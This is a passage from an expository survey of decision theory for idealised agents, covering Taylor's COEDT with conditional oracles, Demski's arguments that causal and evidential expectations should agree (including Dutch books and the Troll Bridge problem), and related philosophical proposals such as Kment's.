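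Taylor had further doubts about how much the rule achieves for agents that use proofs. A misleading conditional might have a short proof even when the proof that its condition is false is long, and an agent with limited time would find only the first. An action that the agent cannot rule out may also occur only in very odd models, such as ones in which the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. Its consequences in those models may be a poor guide to its consequences in reality. And if the agent's axioms ever falsely proved that it would not take an action, the rule would make it take that action, however bad.

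### Conditional probability without the ratio

The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that conditional probability cannot be defined as the ratio P(X and A) / P(A), mainly because the ratio is undefined when P(A) is zero. He prefers to take conditional probability as basic, as Karl Popper's axioms do. These axioms treat the ordinary probability of X as its probability given something certain. The ratio rule still holds when P(A) is above zero, but P(X | A) can also have a value when P(A) is zero. An agent can therefore be certain of taking the 5 and still hold that taking the 10 would give it 10 dollars.

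Another approach keeps the ratio but allows probabilities to be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If the agent assigns an infinitesimal probability e to taking the 10, its expectation conditional on taking the 10 is 10e / e, which is exactly 10, while its overall expectation is 5 + 5e, only infinitesimally more than 5. The philosopher Vann McGee showed that Popper's conditional probabilities and infinitesimal probabilities can be translated into each other, so the two approaches are more similar than they look.

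Neither Popper's axioms nor infinitesimal probabilities require the agent to do anything foolish, which is a clear advantage over exploration. But both permit too many valuations. Popper's axioms allow an agent to value the 10 at either 10 or −10. In the malfunction case, suppose a deliberate choice has infinitesimal probability e and a malfunction has infinitesimal probability m. If m is e², malfunctions are infinitely rarer than deliberate choices and the estimate is infinitely close to 10. If e is m², deliberate choices are infinitely rarer and the estimate is infinitely close to −10. An agent that adopts either formalism still needs a reason to prefer one assignment to another.

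### Taylor's limit construction

COEDT is Taylor's version of EDT, and it offers a particular way of settling these values. It defines the conditional on an action of probability zero as the limit of conditionals on that action as its probability shrinks. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* sets it out for a finite collection of programs that may randomise and that always halt with output 0 or 1. The programs can consult a "conditional oracle", an idealised device that compares two conditional probabilities. Given four programs m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, it answers 1 or 0 according to which of these is greater:

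P(m₁ outputs 1 | n₁ outputs 1) or P(m₂ outputs 1 | n₂ outputs 1)

The programs' behaviour depends on the oracle's answers, and the answers are about the programs' behaviour. Taylor therefore works with a probability distribution over oracles, which she calls Q. A distribution Q "weakly leads to" a distribution Q′ if oracles drawn from Q′ correctly answer questions about how the programs behave with oracles drawn from Q. To avoid division, the comparison is between two products:

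P(m₁ and n₁) × P(n₂) and P(m₂ and n₂) × P(n₁)

Here each letter stands for the event that the program outputs 1. If n₁ has probability zero, both products are zero, and any answer counts as correct. So under a distribution that weakly leads to itself, the agent can still take the 5 while the answer about the 10 is worthless.

Taylor rules this out with "fully mixed" distributions, which give every possible oracle a positive probability. Such distributions exist because the collection of programs is finite, so there are finitely many oracles. A COEDT agent acts on the oracle's answer, and each bill is favoured by some oracles. A fully mixed distribution therefore gives both choices a positive probability, so all the relevant ratios are defined.

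The stricter relation uses only these well-behaved cases. Q "leads to" Q′ if some sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches Q and each member weakly leads to the corresponding member of a sequence approaching Q′. Q also leads to any mixture of the distributions it leads to in this way. A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself, and COEDT is EDT with an oracle drawn from a reflective distribution.

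Taylor proves that a reflective distribution exists by using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns rules that assign to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a set of points in that region. If each set is non-empty and convex, and the rule has a closed graph (when points and members of their assigned sets both converge, the limits also satisfy the rule), then some point belongs to its own assigned set. Here the region is the set of distributions over oracles, and the rule assigns to each distribution Q every distribution that Q leads to. These sets are convex because mixtures are allowed. To show that they are non-empty, Taylor approaches Q through fully mixed distributions, chooses correct answers at each step, and takes the limit of a convergent subsequence. By the theorem, some distribution leads to itself, so it is reflective.

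For the 5-and-10 problem, Taylor simplifies the payoffs so that the agent wins if it takes the 10 and loses if it takes the 5. The agent asks the oracle which choice makes winning more probable and follows the answer. The proof that it takes the 10 has four steps:

1. Let Q be any reflective distribution. Then Q is a limit, or a mixture of limits, of distributions that answer correctly about fully mixed ones.
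2. Under each fully mixed distribution, both choices have positive probability. The probability of winning is 1 given the 10 and 0 given the 5.
3. Every distribution that answers correctly about a fully mixed one must therefore favour the 10 with probability 1.
4. Limits and mixtures of such distributions also favour the 10 with probability 1, so under Q the agent takes the 10.

The agent never explores, so it takes the 5 with probability exactly zero. Small probabilities occur only in the nearby distributions that define its conditionals. Taylor compares this to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in game theory, which keeps only equilibria that can survive the assumption that players occasionally make mistakes.

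In the malfunction case, the result depends on which event the agent conditions on. COEDT conditions on the output of the agent's program, and a cosmic ray that overrides the program does not change what the program would have returned. If the agent instead conditioned on which bill it ended up holding, taking the limit would not help, because with m fixed above zero, 10 − 20 × m / (e + m) falls toward −10 as e shrinks.

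Taylor soon found a problem with sequential choices. The oracle's answers have only two values, so she had split a choice among several actions into a chain of two-action agents, each of which either acts or passes control to the next. She first argued that the fully mixed distributions would make every agent in the chain choose its best action, but later corrected this with a counterexample. The first agent can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, which chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. In one equilibrium, the first agent always passes control and the second always takes 1/2.

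The second agent does so because it expects that if it chooses 1, the first will take 0. Suppose that in the nearby distributions the second agent chooses 1 with a tiny probability e, and that in 90% of those cases the first agent takes 0. Choosing 1 then has a conditional value of 0.1, which is less than 1/2. The probability of the first agent's self-defeating move is 0.9e, which goes to zero in the limit, but the conditional value stays at 0.1. Taylor described this as an irrational threat that matters although nobody carries it out. Oracles with more than two answers could avoid splitting a single choice in this way. She still considered the flaw serious for sequential decisions and for games in which all players share the same payoff.

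COEDT similarly leaves the outcome open when separate COEDT agents play against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual silence and mutual confession are both possible equilibria, so COEDT permits but does not guarantee the cooperation that Christiano's approach recommends between twins.

Taylor later noted that COEDT ensures a conditional exists for each action, even a very rare one, but allows agents to behave insanely in very rare events. She wanted conditional beliefs under which no agent has any chance of taking a strictly dominated action, meaning one that leaves it worse off in every world where it takes the action than in any world where it does not. She wanted this to hold even after conditioning on some of the agents taking any actions that are not strictly dominated. COEDT does not meet this standard, but she thought a similar construction might, perhaps one with infinitesimals.

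## Must counterfactual and conditional expectations agree?

Taylor's construction gives EDT a value for every action, including those the agent will never take. In October 2018, Demski used it to argue that a rational agent's counterfactual expectations, E[U | do(a)], should equal its conditional expectations, E[U | a]. He was not trying to establish EDT itself. Given his broad notion of CDT, his claim is a rule about which counterfactuals to use.

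### Four assumptions

Demski draws a decision problem as a diagram that contains two separate facts about the agent. One is its mixed strategy, meaning the probability with which it will take each action. The other is the action that results. He derives agreement between the theories from four assumptions:

1. Probabilities and causal structure are compatible. Both theories work from the same diagram. CDT reads its arrows as causes, and EDT uses only the probabilities.
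2. The agent explores, so every action has some minimum probability.
3. The agent knows its own mixed strategy.
4. Nothing except the mixed strategy influences the action directly.

Call the strategy D. By the fourth assumption, every earlier fact that bears on the action does so through D. The agent already knows D, which therefore screens off those facts from the action. Only the effects of the action are left to correlate with it:

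E[U | a, D] = E[U | do(a), D]

In the smoking lesion, for example, an agent might decide to smoke with probability 0.9 and roll a die to select the action. The lesion may have influenced the choice of 0.9, but the result of the roll is not evidence about the lesion. Christiano's later argument has the same form, with the inputs to the decision in place of D. A mixed strategy, however, has the advantage of leaving every action possible.

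Demski defends the first assumption as a requirement for a fair comparison, because if the diagram conflicted with the probabilities, the two theories would be applied to different problems. COEDT helps with the next two assumptions. It makes exploration unnecessary, and Taylor's fixed-point proof suggests that an agent can know its own strategy without contradiction.

He considers the fourth assumption the shakiest, since it is easy to write down problems that violate it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can read the agent's strategy but cannot foresee the die roll. The assumption then holds, the action gives no further information about the opaque box, and both theories favour taking both boxes. If the predictor also foresees the die roll, the action and the prediction stay correlated even when the agent knows its strategy, and the assumption fails if the causal diagram shows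 something besides the strategy causing both. Demski thinks such diagrams usually get the causal structure wrong. He thinks the supposed extra cause of the action is better seen as one of its effects, because an agent that experiments with different actions will see the supposed cause change along with them. With the diagram corrected in this way, both theories favour taking one box.

Taylor objected with the example of two copies of a deterministic agent that are far apart and have the same information. An agent unsure what either copy will do expects their actions to match, but the two actions cannot each cause the other. Demski replied that he meant logical causality, and that an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy. On this reading, the assumption holds within each copy's own causal diagram, though no ordinary causal diagram can contain arrows in both directions.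 Because the assumption then depends on logical causality, a philosopher who thinks only physical influence counts has no reason to accept the result.

### The value of the action one takes

Demski's other arguments rest on the requirement that supposing something true should lead only to truths, which is harder to dispute. He writes in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) that asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 3 might produce strange mathematics, but asking what follows from 2 + 2 = 4 should produce ordinary mathematics. Causal statisticians call a similar principle "consistency". *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a version in which an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves all other variables unchanged.

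In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that is certain to take both boxes values that action at $11,000, as EDT does. The theories differ only on the action it will not take, taking one box, which CDT values at $10,000 and EDT at $990,000.

A result that Allan Gibbard and William Harper proved in 1978 shows how much follows from this requirement. Write a □→ s for "if the agent did a, s would result". Among the possibilities in which the agent does a, this counterfactual is true exactly when s is true. So:

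P(a □→ s | a) = P((a □→ s) and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s | a)

An agent's credence in the counterfactual, given that it performs the act, therefore equals the ordinary conditional probability. Standard CDT avoids this result because it uses the agent's credence before acting, P(a □→ s).

In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco uses the result against the philosopher Andy Egan, who wanted a theory between CDT and EDT. In Egan's example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. A certain brain lesion causes both murderous urges and bad aim. Suppose she is 90% confident that she would hit him if she shot, but only 20% confident that she will hit him given that she shoots. If a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and holding fire 0, shooting has a value of 8 under CDT, but −6 under the credences she would have after deciding to shoot. Egan thought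 she should use the later credences. By the lemma, that rule is EDT, so it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which Egan did not want.

Fusco sees two replies for causal theorists. They can say that the appeal to later credences just restates the old evidential argument, or they can deny that an agent should revise its credence in such counterfactuals by conditioning. Fusco prefers the second. Neither reply has to deal with actions of probability zero, because the proof divides by P(a) and so doesn't cover them.

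Demski turns the requirement into a rule that nobody should be able to correct a learning agent's counterfactuals systematically. He imagines a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move first, so the agent always gets 0. Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimate is that the other move would have earned it 1. The agent then keeps choosing whichever move it least expects of itself, and its expectation for each move settles at 1/2, although it never wins anything. It therefore turns down a third option worth 1/4, whereas an agent that conditioned on its moves would expect 0 from each and take the third option.

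### A Dutch book

Demski later constructed a Dutch book against an agent that makes this kind of mistake. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent when offered, that together guarantee it a loss. Demski presented his as a way to formalise Christiano's simple argument. Suppose CDT expects 10 from action a, EDT expects 4, and the agent assigns probability 0.2 to taking a.

1. Before the decision, a bookie offers a certificate that pays 10 − U if the agent takes a, and nothing otherwise. The agent treats its coming action like any other uncertain event, so the certificate is worth 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. It pays 1.
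2. While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for 0.5. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it considers a, it expects U to be 10 and values the certificate at 10 − 10 = 0. If it considers anything else, the certificate pays nothing. Either way, it sells.
3. The agent has paid 1 and received 0.5, so it has lost 0.5 whatever it does.

If EDT's figure were higher, the bookie would reverse the certificate. The bookie needs to know only the two expectations and P(a), which the agent also knows. A defender of CDT might say that by the second step the agent has learned which action it is taking. Demski answers that the agent has made no new observation, and that if it can foresee selling the certificate at a loss whatever it learns, it should not have bought it.

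The argument assumes that buying the certificate does not affect the later choice. Dutch books usually assume that bets don't affect anything else, but this bet is about the agent's own action and could affect it. One commenter thought the argument needed to model that effect. Demski suggested making the stakes too small to matter.

The agent will never pay more for the certificate than P(a) times the gap between the two expectations, so it can never lose more than that. With a gap of 6, the limit is 1.2 when P(a) is 0.2, 0.06 when it is 0.01, and 0 when it is 0. In Newcomb's problem, the gap is so large that even a CDT agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking one box could lose up to about $979. But the bookie can't sell anything to an agent that is certain to take both boxes, so the Dutch book fails when P(a) is 0, which is the case that raises the problem in Christiano's second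 post.

COEDT could supply the missing conditional expectation, but the certificate would still be worthless. Demski considered paying the agent to accept a bet on *a* and later charging it to cancel, but the agent can avoid the charge by not taking *a*. He could show only that CDT prefers taking *a* and paying to cancel the bet over taking *a* with the bet in place.

Alex Mennen objected that a deterministic decision theory gives no obvious reason for several actions to have positive probability, and that the argument fails once one says where the probabilities come from. Suppose they come from forced exploration. The agent chooses another action, b, and sells the certificate as part of that choice, but 20% of the time exploration makes it take a instead. If it still holds the certificate in those cases, it gains an average of 5 in them and loses 0.5 in the other 80%. Its overall expected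 gain is 0.6, so this is not a Dutch book. Mennen added that an agent might instead be unsure of its action because it expects to learn something before acting. Its expectations can then change, and the certificate has to specify which ones it refers to.

Demski granted that the argument does not apply to an agent that knows what it will do. But CDT is supposed to apply to every kind of agent, including ones that explore, and he thinks it recommends that an exploring agent accept the losing trades. He also pointed out that an agent can follow a deterministic procedure without knowing its result, because it may not have had time to work out which action is best. The second point is stronger. The first changes the claim from an agent losing money to a theory giving bad advice, and Mennen's example casts doubt on whether an exploring agent that followed the advice would lose anything.

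A different Dutch book avoids the difficulty because the agent's mistake concerns an action it really takes. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and has put $3 in every box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. A CDT buyer must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it. On average he loses $0.25. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20, he foresees this loss and pays, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Unlike Demski's Dutch book, this one needs a predictor, and a buyer whom nobody could predict would avoid the expected loss on the boxes.

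### Troll Bridge

These are all arguments that CDT should match EDT, but Demski does not side with EDT. His main reason is *Troll Bridge*, a problem whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely, −10 if the bridge blows up under it, and 0 if it stays away. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

The agent follows EDT, is certain of anything it can prove, and uses a version of the chicken rule. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and stays away if it assigns probability zero to not crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays away if they tie. The troll counts the chicken rule as a bad reason to cross, but the agent should never cross for that reason if its logic is consistent.

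The proof uses Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Since the agent is certain of whatever it can prove, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying away. It cannot have crossed because crossing looked better.
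4. It must therefore have crossed under the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it stays away. It would stay away even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it has ruled out a safe crossing and so gives no weight to the possible gain of 10. Yet if it had preferred to cross, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

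Troll Bridge has the same pattern as the malfunction case, but a circular proof is enough to make the agent expect a bad outcome, without any real fault. The chicken rule triggers the troll, but removing the rule would allow the misleading proofs of the 5-and-10 problem again. Exploration doesn't help if the troll punishes that too. An agent that learns to predict mathematical facts over time may cross safely for many rounds, then discover the proof and stop.

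One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that insists on proof before acting would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Demski agreed that the case was not obvious and accepted that an agent limited to proofs has reason not to cross. But he compared the reasoning to considering a chess move, where a player should work out what the move leads to without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise, a move may look mad only because the player always avoids it.

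### Two expectations that agree without being the same

A CDT agent can cross. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives it a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, which need not change when the agent proves something about crossing. Step 3 of the proof then fails, because even if S were provable, the agent might still cross because crossing looked better, and the troll would let it pass. Without step 3, Löb's theorem cannot be applied, so S goes unproved and the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations are then equal, so a bookie cannot exploit the agent. They would differ only in the hypothetical case used in the proof, where S is provable.

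The troll could instead punish any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that the troll would then punish everyone who does not decide as EDT does. Since EDT agents do not cross, nobody could cross, and the problem would no longer show a mistake.

Christiano has not worked out what would keep the two expectations equal, and experience alone may not be enough. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the large one. If p is its probability of taking one box, its expected payoffs in dollars are 10p for one box and 1 + 10p for both under the physical view of causality, and 10 and 1 under the logical view. An agent that holds the physical view and finds $10 after taking one box will conclude that it would have got $11 by taking both. It never has to test that conclusion, so the error can last indefinitely.

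Demski considered replacing counterfactuals with conditional bets, which are refunded if the agent doesn't take the action. The logical view would then stop losing money on untested claims. But the bets would have to ignore some proofs about the consequences of actions, or the Troll Bridge problem would return, and this means giving up the ratio formula even where it is well defined. He also expects that the agent would still need the chicken rule, because bets that are always refunded give no information about an action of probability zero.

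### The move towards updatelessness

Demski had already tried another direction in January 2019, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He had come to doubt that a Dutch book gives a reason to favour EDT in particular. A Dutch book exposes a conflict between what an agent wants before a decision and what it wants when deciding. Both CDT and EDT have such conflicts in some problems, and UDT was designed to remove them.

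The problem of actions with probability zero did much to change Christiano's mind. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the small one holds $100. A perfect predictor simulates the agent looking at two full boxes and puts $1,000 in the large box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. An agent that really sees two full boxes can therefore be certain that it will take only one, and it cannot learn from experience what would happen if it took both. If it also has a rule against doing what it is certain it will do, that rule forces it to take both.

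Demski's solution was to let the agent suspect that it is the simulation. The agent then can't infer from a full box what it will do, and its choice can affect what the real agent finds. With suitable rules for estimating whether it is the simulation or the real agent, CDT and EDT can each reach the policy that UDT recommends. The real agent earns $1,000 by taking one box, but $100 if its policy is to take both. Wei Dai pointed out in a correction that the match is imperfect, because UDT is better at coordinating an agent's separate choices.

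Demski no longer endorses this direction. When he revised the Dutch book, he answered his own doubt by restricting the argument to problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent does, not on what it would have done in other situations. He argued that EDT's preferences before and during a decision agree in these problems, which include the original Newcomb's problem. By 2021 he treated updatelessness as a separate problem from counterfactuals.

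### If the action is already determined

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment also combines the two theories, but in a different way. He argues that an agent should hold fixed the facts its decision does not causally affect, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. The agent should therefore use EDT on the supposition that the past and the laws of nature determine its action, and CDT on the supposition that they do not. It should then average the two evaluations, weighting each by how likely it thinks the corresponding supposition is.

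Kment's main evidence is Ahmed's bet on the past, which concerns the proposition P that the past and the laws determine that the agent's arm stays down. Raising the arm pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. If the agent's credence in P is p, standard CDT values raising the arm at 11p − 1 and keeping it down at 11p − 10, so it recommends raising the arm. But an agent that is certain of determinism knows that raising the arm will lose $1 and keeping it down will win $1, so Kment sides with EDT in this case.

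On this view, the deterministic programs in Christiano's debate would be evidential reasoners, since their code and inputs determine what they do. Kment's account doesn't specify how they should value an action they know they will not take. A program certain that it is determined to take the 5 assigns probability zero to the assumption that taking the 10 is compatible with the facts.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way for an agent to evaluate an action that its policy gives probability zero. The agent infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one, and asks how other agents would behave there. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who considers defecting may infer a universe in which the other player defects too. The value of the untaken action depends on which universe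 the agent infers, so the agent still needs a good reason to infer one over another.
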